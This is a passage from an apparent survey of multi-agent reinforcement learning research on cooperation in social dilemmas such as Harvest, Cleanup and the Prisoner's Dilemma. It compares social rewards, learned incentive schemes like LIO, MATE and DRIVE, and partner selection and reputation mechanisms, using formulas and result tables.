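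In Cleanup the results were reversed. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider discourages eating apples but doesn't encourage cleaning. Guilt gives an agent a direct reason to clean, since cleaning grows apples for those who have fewer. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the groups had high collective returns without losing much to fines.

To test whether timing mattered, the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward. Delayed guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. This is good evidence that inequity aversion works partly by alerting agents to harm much earlier than they would otherwise discover it.

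However, guilt produced cooperation only when a large proportion of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". A selfish agent can eat the apples that guilty agents grow and feel no pressure to clean. Envy offers more protection, because an envious agent can fine a selfish one. Du and colleagues argue that an agent that meets strangers must be able to cooperate with those who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. Guilt provides only the first ability, which is one reason other researchers have instead rewarded agents for reciprocating.

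### Rewarding influence

Inequity-averse agents must see what every other agent earns, and in practice that information may be private. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by rewarding agents for influencing what others do. This requires information about the others' actions but not their rewards. Agent k receives a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and an influence reward:

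cₖ = Σ D_KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

The sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's actions in its situation sⱼ after the action agent k actually took. The second gives those probabilities averaged over the actions agent k might have taken instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If agent j cleans with probability 0.9 after agent k's move, but would have cleaned with probability 0.5 on average, the influence reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The reward is zero if agent k's move makes no difference.

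The formula doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful influence, so an agent could also earn the reward by getting in another's way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation may depend on the environment. In their runs, agents often gained influence by providing useful information. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Agents that could not see the orchard could tell from that agent's movements whether apples had grown, and changed their plans accordingly.

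The researchers tested three versions. In the first, the training system read the other agents' policies directly to calculate influence. The second let agents send messages and rewarded them for messages that changed what others did. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and calculated its own influence from those predictions. The final collective returns, with Hughes and colleagues' results for inequity aversion, were:

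| Social reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than selfish learning in both worlds, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The third version is the most realistic, because agents need no access to one another's rewards or policies. It had the best result in Cleanup but the weakest of the three in Harvest.

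The message version partly addresses the worry that influence could be harmful. The agents learned how to act from extrinsic reward alone, so they had a reason to respond to a message only if it helped them. Agents that responded more to messages tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues caution that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since an agent that sends false messages loses its influence only if the others meet it again.

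### When everyone is an altruist

Jaques and colleagues also trained strongly altruistic agents, which valued the others' rewards at 85% of their own. These agents had a higher collective return than selfish ones, but their rewards were extremely unequal because some agents still had to eat the apples. In Cleanup, at least one agent earned nothing whenever the collective return was above 20.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a mixture of preferences would work better. They gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided, expressed as an angle:

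θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = r − w |θ* − θ|

The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between its target θ* and the actual angle θ, and w sets the size of the penalty. A target of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means all the reward goes to the others. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so an agent with a target of 45° gets no penalty when rewards are equal, whether the harvest is large or almost nothing.

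Each population had 30 agents, and every episode brought together five of them at random. In some populations all the agents had the same target. In others the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The Harvest version had separate patches of apples. The main results were:

| Targets | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
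|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Among the pure altruists, most agents supported the group while a few took nearly all the apples. The mixed populations with an average target of 75° shared rewards much more equally, and in Cleanup their return was more than three times as high. Within one such population in each world, the agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to start cleaning while apples remained, which kept the orchard from running out.

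McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of preferences for these results, but the experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target. No population consisted entirely of agents with a target of 75°, so the mixed groups may have done better because their agents were less extreme than pure altruists. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where mixing the targets made little difference to the return. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median returns in Harvest when the average target was high, but the researchers found no significant effect in Cleanup.

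Diversity may be more useful for preparing agents to interact with new partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that varied targets produced varied behaviour across several kinds of dilemma. Agents that learned to respond to this variety did better in some situations with partners they had never met.

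### Combining altruism with fairness

Another way to prevent a few agents from taking everything is to make each agent value both the size of the rewards and how equal they are. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a manuscript that went online only in July 2026, used the following formula for two agents:

U = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

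A lower α makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ makes it give more weight to equality. At ρ = 1, U is a weighted average of the rewards. With α = 0.5, for example, rewards of 10 and 0 are worth 5, the same as rewards of 5 and 5. Lowering ρ to 0.5 reduces the value of the unequal rewards to 2.5, while the equal ones are still worth 5. The agents applied the formula to the total rewards they expected over time, so the rewards did not need to be equal at every step.

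In Cleanup, the researchers trained pairs of agents ten times with each method and made half of all cleaning attempts fail. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs with the combined reward and in two with inequity aversion. With selfish rewards or a common reward, one agent always cleaned while the other ate. The combined reward gave a collective return of about 310 per episode, compared with 180 for a common reward, 140 for inequity aversion and 120 for selfish agents. When cleaning always worked, the combined reward had a smaller advantage, and both agents cleaned in six of ten runs.

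A stronger preference for altruism increased the amount of cleaning, but at the extreme it also made the rewards and the work very unequal. A stronger preference for fairness made both more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning much.

The evidence from Harvest is weaker. With two agents, the combined reward had a return of about 720, compared with 580 for a common reward and 490 for selfish agents, but each method had only one training run. Harvest is also easier to sustain with two agents than with five. When Wei and colleagues trained groups of five, returns still fell during training, and changing the fairness setting from 1 to −1 made no significant difference. An extreme setting of −10 only reduced the decline. The combined reward therefore solved unequal work in a pair but did not reliably protect a shared resource in a larger group.

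### Where should the weights come from?

Most of these results depend on weights that the researchers tuned for each world. McKee and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.2 in Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup. In the version with learned predictions, Jaques and colleagues got the best results with an influence weight of 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. Wei and colleagues changed the fairness setting from 0.2 to 0.6 between the two worlds. Inequity aversion also requires the designer to know whether the world calls for guilt or envy. Researchers can work out these choices in a simulation they can run thousands of times, but having to make them is a problem for agents that must work in a world nobody has tested.

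This objection has some replies. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the same prosocial weight of 0.5 in all their games. Jaques and colleagues showed that rewarding influence still helped on average across their five best settings, so their results did not come from a single lucky choice. Other researchers have replaced hand-tuning with a longer automatic search in which evolution selects the reward.

A third approach is to take the weight from human data. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a risky lottery. In some rounds the choice also affected a partner. The researchers estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness if they, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used this estimate, 1.118, as the weight of a guilt penalty. An agent that chose the lottery lost 1.118 times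 the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average.

With the estimated weight of 1.118, agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 gave rates of 10.1%, 15.0% and 39.8%. The match is limited evidence for this weight because the estimate had a standard error of 7.39, so the human data are compatible with anything from a large negative weight to a large positive one. The estimate came from happiness ratings alone, although the study's subtitle describes the method as "neurally grounded". It is also measured in points of happiness, and there is no reason why one point of happiness should equal one point of payoff. Mehta and Shah trained the agents only once with each weight, so the difference between the rates for weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance.

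Even a precise estimate would not show that guilt produces cooperation, because choosing a safe payoff is different from cooperating in a social dilemma. In this experiment, the selfish agents had the highest total return. The study describes a way to make agents behave more like people in a particular task, which is a different goal from making a group do well.

### Would a self-interested owner install one?

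A company or household that buys an agent wants it to earn extrinsic reward and has no direct interest in its guilt or altruism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosocial agent earns less of that reward than a selfish opponent. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) examines this problem for agents that decide when to run household appliances.

In one example, two households want to run an appliance at the same time of day. If both do, demand pushes up the price and each pays $500. If one household moves to another time, its cost is $550, including the inconvenience, and the other's is $250. Neither will move by itself, but if they took turns, each would average $400.

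One design gives agents a bonus for taking turns. The bonus is proportional to the extra amount an agent pays by cooperating instead of following its best selfish schedule, but the agent receives it only when its own costs and those of the population are both below their recent averages. The calculation uses total demand and prices, so households do not have to reveal their preferences or bills. In learning experiments with two agents, those with the bonus began to take turns, and their costs fell.

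To study which behaviour would spread, Perera and colleagues used a simpler model with two households. If both keep their preferred times, each has a cost of 1. If only one moves, its cost is 1.5 and the other's is 0. They ran 1,000 simulations from random starting populations. When the chance of another round was 0.51, populations without the bonus mostly kept to their preferred times. With the bonus, they took turns, which reduced the average cost by about 25%. However, the bonus was very large in this case, at about 49 per round, compared with a highest possible cost of 2.5.

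When a population with the bonus was matched with one without it, both lost less than when neither had it, so an owner would not be worse off for installing it. But the other side often gained more, because agents with the bonus were more likely to take the first inconvenient turn. With a 0.51 chance of another round, an agent that moves first loses an average of 1.5/1.51, or about 0.99 per round, while its partner loses 0.51. The owner's loss falls by less than 1%, while the loss of the neighbour who did nothing falls by almost half. When the chance of another round is 0.95, the average losses are 0.77 and 0.73, so both have a good reason to take part.

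The owner's incentive to build in a social reward therefore depends on the game. The reward can benefit the owner financially where cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agent's behaviour can lead its partner to cooperate, as in the Stag Hunt or in long-term turn-taking. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a selfish partner, it only costs the owner money.

### How stable was the cooperation?

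Of the four tests of stability, the studies that trained groups with social rewards covered only parts of the first three:

| Study | Continued learning | Selfish agents | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | To the end of training | Present from the start | Not tested |
| Hughes and colleagues | To the end of training | Present from the start | Not tested |
| Jaques and colleagues | To the end of training | Present from the start in one version | Not tested |
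| McKee and colleagues | Until returns levelled off | Not tested | New groups from the same population |
| Wei and colleagues | Held in pairs, declined in Harvest groups of five | Not tested | Not tested |
| Perera and colleagues | To the end of training | In a mathematical model | Not tested |

Mehta and Shah ran none of the four tests because they stopped the agents' learning before measuring their choices. Madhushani and colleagues did test agents with unfamiliar partners, but success in some situations does not show that the agents could withstand a determined free rider.

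Training alongside selfish agents is easier than meeting them after training. The envious agent in Harvest could learn whom to fine while the selfish agents were learning to avoid fines. A selfish newcomer would already have formed its habits, and the group might have stopped fining because everyone was behaving well. Cooperation under a social reward can also fade as training continues, as it did when the language model in *Avalon-M1* trained on collective rewards.

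None of these studies removed the social reward after agents had learned to cooperate, so they don't show whether agents would go on cooperating without it. The delay experiment by Hughes and colleagues came closest, but it delayed the reward throughout training and showed only that the reward has to arrive on time for agents to learn to cooperate.

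## Can incentives be learned, and does cooperation last when they change or stop?

A designer can have a system learn which incentives to give while the agents train, instead of tuning a social reward by hand. The incentives can come from a central planner or from the agents themselves. An incentive changes an agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from it, so whoever gives the incentive has to anticipate that learning.

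### A planner that looks one step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a planner to games between two learners. After each round, the planner sees both moves and gives each player an extra reward or penalty. It tries to maximise the players' expected collective return. The extra rewards and penalties don't count towards that return, so they affect it only once the players change their behaviour, which makes the task hard for ordinary reinforcement learning.

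The planner therefore predicts each player's next learning step. Player i has a parameter θᵢ that sets how often it cooperates, and it adjusts θᵢ in whichever direction increases its total reward:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

Here Vᵢ is the player's expected reward from the game, Vᵢᵖ is its expected payment from the planner, ηᵢ is the size of the step, and ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to θᵢ. Once all the players have taken this step, the collective return will be approximately V + Σ Δθᵢ ∇ᵢV. The planner changes its own parameters, θₚ, to increase that figure:

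Δθₚ = ηₚ Σ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) ∇ᵢV

The term in brackets measures how a change in payments affects player i's next step, and ∇ᵢV measures how that step affects the collective return. The planner therefore increases a payment if doing so pushes a player in a direction that raises the collective return.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a player gained 1 point by defecting whatever its partner did. If a player cooperates with probability p, and the planner pays a bonus b for cooperating and charges a fine f for defecting, the player's gradient is p(1 − p)(b + f − 1). The player therefore learns to cooperate once b + f exceeds 1. Each player that switches to cooperating adds 2 points to the collective return, which gives the planner a reason to raise b and f.

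A bonus and a fine of the same size have the same effect on a player's learning, but the bonus applies only when the player cooperates and the fine only when it defects. The players started out cooperating 25% of the time, so a bonus of 1 would average 0.25 points per player per round, and a fine of 1 would average 0.75. At 99% cooperation, the bonus would average 0.99 and the fine 0.01. The planner had a small penalty for the size of its interventions, and it learned to keep them small by rewarding cooperation at first and later fining defection instead. As defection became rare, the total fines per round fell towards zero.

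### Switching the planner off

Baumann and colleagues ran the planner for 4,000 episodes, then switched it off and let the players learn for another 4,000. In all three games, each player received a reward of 3 when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. The table gives the probability that both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Payoffs to exploiter and exploited | No planner | With planner | After switch-off |
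|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 and 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 and 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 and 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the Stag Hunt because neither player could gain by abandoning it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could gain a point by defecting, and cooperation nearly disappeared. The result for Chicken, 53.8%, varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. A player in Chicken can gain half a point by exploiting a cooperator, so cooperation was probably still declining when the experiment ended.

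These players had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have learned to answer defection with defection while the planner was active. The experiment shows that payments have no lasting effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma between learners that cannot reciprocate, but learners with a memory might behave differently.

Theory helps explain the contrast between the games. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) studied a mediator that can pay players but not fine them. They assumed only that each player's average regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with its best fixed strategy, shrinks towards zero. They proved that the mediator can steer such players to an existing equilibrium with average payments that also shrink towards zero. In games where each player makes a single choice per round, the upper bound on the average payment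 falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so it is a tenth as large in a game 10,000 times as long.

In the Stag Hunt above, for example, the mediator could promise 1.5 points to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting would then be the better choice whatever the partner did, and the mediator would pay nothing once both hunted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would have to pay each cooperator at least 1 point every round, forever, to match the gain from defecting. A planner that can also impose fines avoids this expense because a fine costs nothing while nobody defects, but the planner must remain in place to impose it.

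Zhang and colleagues also proved that no fixed total budget is enough for every length of game. Their proof has to cover players that could ignore a fixed sum altogether and still have negligible average regret over a long enough game. This is consistent with the Stag Hunt result, where cooperation continued after the planner stopped paying, because those learners responded to every payment and, once they were cooperating, their own rewards kept them there.

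The planner in these runs knew the players' exact expected rewards. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 52% in Chicken and 96% in the Stag Hunt. The extra reward it gave rose from an average of less than 1 point a round to between 2.7 and 4.9. In another version, the planner could only move reward from one player to the other. That worked almost perfectly in Chicken, but cooperation in the Stag Hunt fell to 69%, with large differences between runs. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the Stag Hunt requires making mutual cooperation more attractive to both players at once, which a transfer between them cannot do.

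A planner can also learn incentives from examples of good and bad group behaviour. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes a method that ranks recorded behaviour by the group's resilience and infers a reward function from the ranking. With the learned rewards, the system lasted longer and collapsed less often. However, the method assumes that the designer can see the full state of the world and knows when disruptions will happen.

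### Agents that pay one another

A central planner needs authority over every agent, which may be impossible when the agents have different owners. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the agents reward each other. Its method, LIO, gives each agent an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. This function uses the agent's observations and the other agents' actions to set a reward of zero or more for each of those agents.

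A simpler design would add a "give reward" action to the agent's usual moves. But giving a reward benefits the giver only after the receiver has learned from it, usually several episodes later, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. In the experiments, agents with this extra action cooperated in some runs but not in others.

LIO calculates the effect of a payment on the receiver's learning in four steps:

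1. The agents play an episode, and their incentive functions make payments.
2. Each receiver j updates its policy parameters to θ̂ⱼ, treating the payments like any other reward.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver i adjusts the parameters φᵢ of its incentive function, based on what it earned from the game in the new episode.

The last step uses the chain rule from calculus:

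∂Jᵢ/∂φᵢ = Σ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂φᵢ)(∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ)

Jᵢ is the giver's return from the game in the new episode, and the sum runs over the receivers. ∂θ̂ⱼ/∂φᵢ measures how the payments changed receiver j's policy. The giver can calculate this by differentiating through the receiver's update rule, which it knows or estimates. ∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ measures how that change affected the giver's return. The giver also subtracts a cost for the payments it made.

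Yang and colleagues analyzed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Defecting gains the receiver 1 point whatever the giver does. If the giver gives a reward of c for cooperation and d for defection, the receiver's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to c − d − 1. The giver gets 2 points more when the receiver cooperates, either −1 instead of −3 or 0 instead of −2. Each of the giver's updates therefore raises c and lowers d, until c − d is above 1 and the receiver learns to cooperate. When both agents use LIO, they converge to mutual cooperation.

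This proof leaves out the points an agent would lose by rewarding another, and the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments also set that loss to zero. The experiments therefore show that agents will reward cooperation when doing so doesn't lower their own score. If the giver lost every point it gave, both agents could still benefit in principle, because the giver gains 2 points from the receiver's cooperation and the receiver loses only 1 by cooperating. But neither the proof nor these experiments show that agents would find such an arrangement.

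In the experiments, two LIO agents came close to the best combined reward of −2 per round. When one LIO agent played against an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself.

The Cleanup experiments used two agents on small maps, with no tagging beam. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and gave the cleaner rewards. Together they collected far more than ordinary learners or agents with built-in guilt, and almost as much as a system that controlled both agents centrally. But here too, the giver lost only a ten-thousandth of a point for each point it gave. Yang and colleagues found that learning was sensitive to the size of this penalty. If it is too high, agents stop giving rewards before any agent has learned what the rewards do, and if it is zero, they may give rewards for nothing useful.

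The payments also became less accurate. Midway through training, the apple picker paid much more for shots that cleaned waste than for shots that missed. Later it began to pay for misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing, which left no new misses to learn from.

### Who gains from the payments?

Some agents do worse with incentives than without them. In the Escape Room, another of Yang and colleagues' games, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever that opens a door, which lets the other leave and earn 10. In a version with fixed roles, the agent at the door learned to reward its partner for pulling the lever. The rewards later fell below 1 point, and the partner kept pulling only because it rarely tried anything else by then and so had not discovered that it would do better to stop.

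Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitation as how much more an agent would have earned if the agents had learned independently, without payments. In the thesis's Escape Room test, the exit reward was only 1.1, and independent learners stayed put and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to leave through the door and stopped paying the other, which kept pulling the lever and ended up below 0.

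Chelărescu then added an action that let agents refuse incoming payments. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning 0. However, the game made a fair deal very hard to find. Pulling the lever carried a penalty of 1 and the exit gave a reward of 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 would have left both agents better off. With the original exit reward of 10, this range would be much wider, and agents that could refuse payments might still reach a deal.

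In Cleanup, the payer lost out. Chelărescu found that the apple picker, which paid the cleaner, ended with about −60 points and the cleaner with about 100, whereas independent learners earned about 5 each. When the picker tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. The combined return was four times that of independent learners, so the arrangement would look successful if judged by that measure alone, even though the picker would have been better off without it. Letting agents refuse payments would not have helped, because the picker's problem was paying too much.

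### Tokens that a neighbour can reject

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, made rejection part of the exchange itself. In their protocol, called MATE, each agent checks after every step whether things are going at least as well as it expected:

r + γV(next) − V(now) ≥ 0

Here r is the reward the agent just received, γ is the discount factor, and V is the agent's estimate of future rewards. If the agent passes this check, it sends its neighbours a token worth x as thanks. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It replies with +x if it passes and −x if it is still worse off than expected. An agent that profits at a neighbour's expense can therefore receive a penalty for sending its thanks. Each agent learns from its game reward plus the largest token it received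 and the lowest reply, so one reply of −x is enough to cause a penalty.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, worked out how tokens change the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 2x | 0 + x |
| **Defect** | 5 − x | 1 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if x is at least 2/3, and against a defector if x is at least 1. The token must therefore be worth at least 1 for this to hold in both cases.

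With a token of 1, MATE agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while ordinary learners and agents with a simple gift action ended in mutual defection. In the game Coin, an agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2 points. MATE had the highest collective return in Coin, and LIO had the second highest. In the two-player version, one LIO agent seems to have collected most of the coins while rewarding the other for staying away.

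In Harvest with six agents, most of the methods did about equally well. With twelve, groups using LIO, gifts or ordinary learning improved at first but then became more aggressive and collected less. The MATE agents maintained their returns until training ended. Phan and colleagues also made one agent ignore the protocol. This had no visible effect in twelve-agent Harvest. In four-player Coin it reduced returns, but they stayed above those of ordinary learners. The disruptive agent was present throughout training, so the experiment did not test how the group would handle a newcomer.

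Cooperation depended heavily on the size of the token. In four-player Coin, a token of 1 worked far better than any other value tested. With larger tokens, one agent often bribed the others to keep away from the coins. In Harvest, with a token of 4, neighbouring agents earned more by thanking each other for doing nothing than by picking apples. Only agents with no neighbours in sight still had a reason to pick, and they did so greedily. Idle agents could collect tokens without cooperating because the senders gave up no reward, so each exchange created new reward.

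### When the game's rewards change

If all the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma double to 10, 6, 2 and 0, the dilemma is the same, but the smallest token that works rises to 2. With a token of 1, exploiting a cooperator yields 10 − 1 = 9, while mutual cooperation yields 6 + 2 = 8, so the agents again have a reason to defect.

Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, found that a token of 1 also failed in Coin when they scaled the rewards down. When each agent chose its own token, pairs with equal tokens of 1 or 2 cooperated well, but a pair with tokens of 1 and 2 cooperated less, and an agent with a much larger token could manipulate its partner. To solve this, they had agents estimate a suitable value from their own expected rewards, then agree on an average without revealing their individual estimates.

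DRIVE, which Altmann, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses differences in reward instead of a fixed token. An agent that passes the same check as in MATE sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The first agent then adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. With several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference.

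With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose one agent keeps exploiting the other. The exploiter sends 5. The exploited agent has an average of 0, so it replies with 0 − 5 = −5. The exploiter's reward becomes 5 − 5 = 0, and the exploited agent's becomes 0 − (−5) = 5. The temptation and sucker payoffs have changed places:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

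Cooperation is now dominant, since 3 is more than 0 and 5 is more than 1. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to them, does not change this.

The full swap happens only if the exploited agent has been exploited in every round. If the agents cooperated in nine rounds out of ten and one exploited the other in the tenth, the exploited agent's average reward would be 2.7. Its reply would be 2.7 − 5 = −2.3, and the exploiter would keep 2.7 points instead of 0. DRIVE therefore penalises occasional exploitation much less than the table suggests. Altmann and colleagues used the average so that agents would respond to persistent exploitation rather than to a single unlucky result.

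In tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin and the twelve-agent Harvest, DRIVE did about as well as MATE when rewards stayed the same. The tests then changed the scale of the rewards during training in four ways. Rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, started at ten times the original size and rose in steps, or moved up and down while fading towards zero.

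DRIVE was largely unaffected by the first three changes. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero and the dilemma briefly disappeared, but soon recovered. MATE held up only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards. In the other cases cooperation fell, sometimes below that of ordinary learners. LIO held up in four-player Coin but deteriorated in the other games. Although it learns its payments, it could not adapt them well enough to the new scale. These tests changed every agent's rewards in the same way at the same time, so they don't show how DRIVE would perform if only some agents' rewards changed.

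DRIVE also relies on agents to report their rewards honestly. In the two-player game, an exploiter that sends no message gets no reply, so it keeps all 5 points. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent gives up the benefits of the exchange. But mutual cooperation gives each agent only 3 points, so an agent that could choose would have a reason to exploit its partner and stay silent. The agents in the experiments had no such choice because the protocol was built into their training, but if agents had different owners, someone would have to enforce it.

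## Does changing who meets whom produce cooperation?

Environment redesign can make cooperation worthwhile without adding anything to the agents' rewards. If agents can choose their partners, see one another's reputations or cut their links to defectors, an agent that cooperates now may get better partners later, or better treatment from them. A designer can also assign partners, as in assortative matchmaking, which groups agents with similar recent behaviour.

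### Choosing a partner by its last move

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) studied Q-learners that picked their own partners. In each round, every agent saw the last move of every other agent and chose one of them for a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The chosen agent could not refuse, so an agent chosen by several others played several games that round. Agents received no separate reward for choosing a partner.

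Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to decide whether to cooperate. The second network took only the partner's last move as input, which left four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its reverse. Tit-for-tat here copies the partner's last move even if that move was against another agent, so an agent can punish a defector it has never met.

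With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner selection, they went through four phases, averaged over 14 runs:

| Episodes (approximate) | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | To defect, since they could not yet pick good partners |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick partners that had just cooperated, and exploit them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | To defect against defectors and cooperate with cooperators |
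| After 15,000 | To keep cooperating, mostly through tit-for-tat |

Cooperators survived the second phase because other agents chose them so often. The lowest payoff was 0, so the extra games could not lower their total, and they earned 3 points whenever a partner cooperated. At episode 2,500 they were earning about as much as everyone else.

Tit-for-tat then made exploitation less profitable than cooperation. Suppose an agent always defects and picks partners that have just cooperated. It earns 4 points from an unconditional cooperator but only 1 from a tit-for-tat player, which sees the agent's record and defects. If a share t of these partners play tit-for-tat, the defector averages 4 − 3t points. An agent with a cooperative record earns 3 from either kind, so always defecting earns less once t is above one third. Defectors also play fewer games because few agents choose them.

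But unconditional cooperators, not tit-for-tat players, earned the most. A tit-for-tat player that punished a defector then had a defection on its own record, so fewer agents chose it as a partner in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this by relying on others to punish defectors, which is called second-order free riding. If too many agents switched to unconditional cooperation, defecting would become profitable again.

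The result also depended on how much the agents explored. Agents that explored more moved through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end, while those that explored too little did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues did not return the trained agents to random matching, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have kept cooperating without partner selection.

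### Reputations that allow for just punishment

A record of last moves treats punishing a defector and exploiting a cooperator as the same thing. Reputation systems can separate them. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have behaved well towards others, and a social norm decides what counts as behaving well. After each game, the norm labels an agent good or bad according to its move and its partner's label. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, describe four common norms:

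| Norm | Cooperate with good | Cooperate with bad | Defect against good | Defect against bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Only stern judging and simple standing let an agent punish a defector and keep its good name.

The value of a good name is easy to calculate in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Suppose everyone else cooperates with good agents and defects against bad ones. An agent that defects against a good partner saves c now, but its next partner will withhold b if it sees the bad label. If partners see labels with probability q and otherwise assume the best, cooperating is worthwhile when:

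γqb > c

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, proved that this is the condition for such discrimination to be stable among Q-learners under image scoring, provided the learners always defect against bad partners. They also found that γ > c/b is enough to make all of the "leading eight" stable when everyone can see the labels. The leading eight, which include stern judging and simple standing, are a family of norms and matching strategies that evolutionary theory had already identified as stable.

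### A stable norm that learners did not use

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested the stern judging norm on ten Q-learners. A central authority applied the norm with an error rate of one in a thousand, and each episode had 200 random encounters. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost and the discount factor was 0.99, so a good reputation was worth almost five times the cost of cooperating. Models in which agents copy their successful peers predict 70% to 75% cooperation under these conditions.

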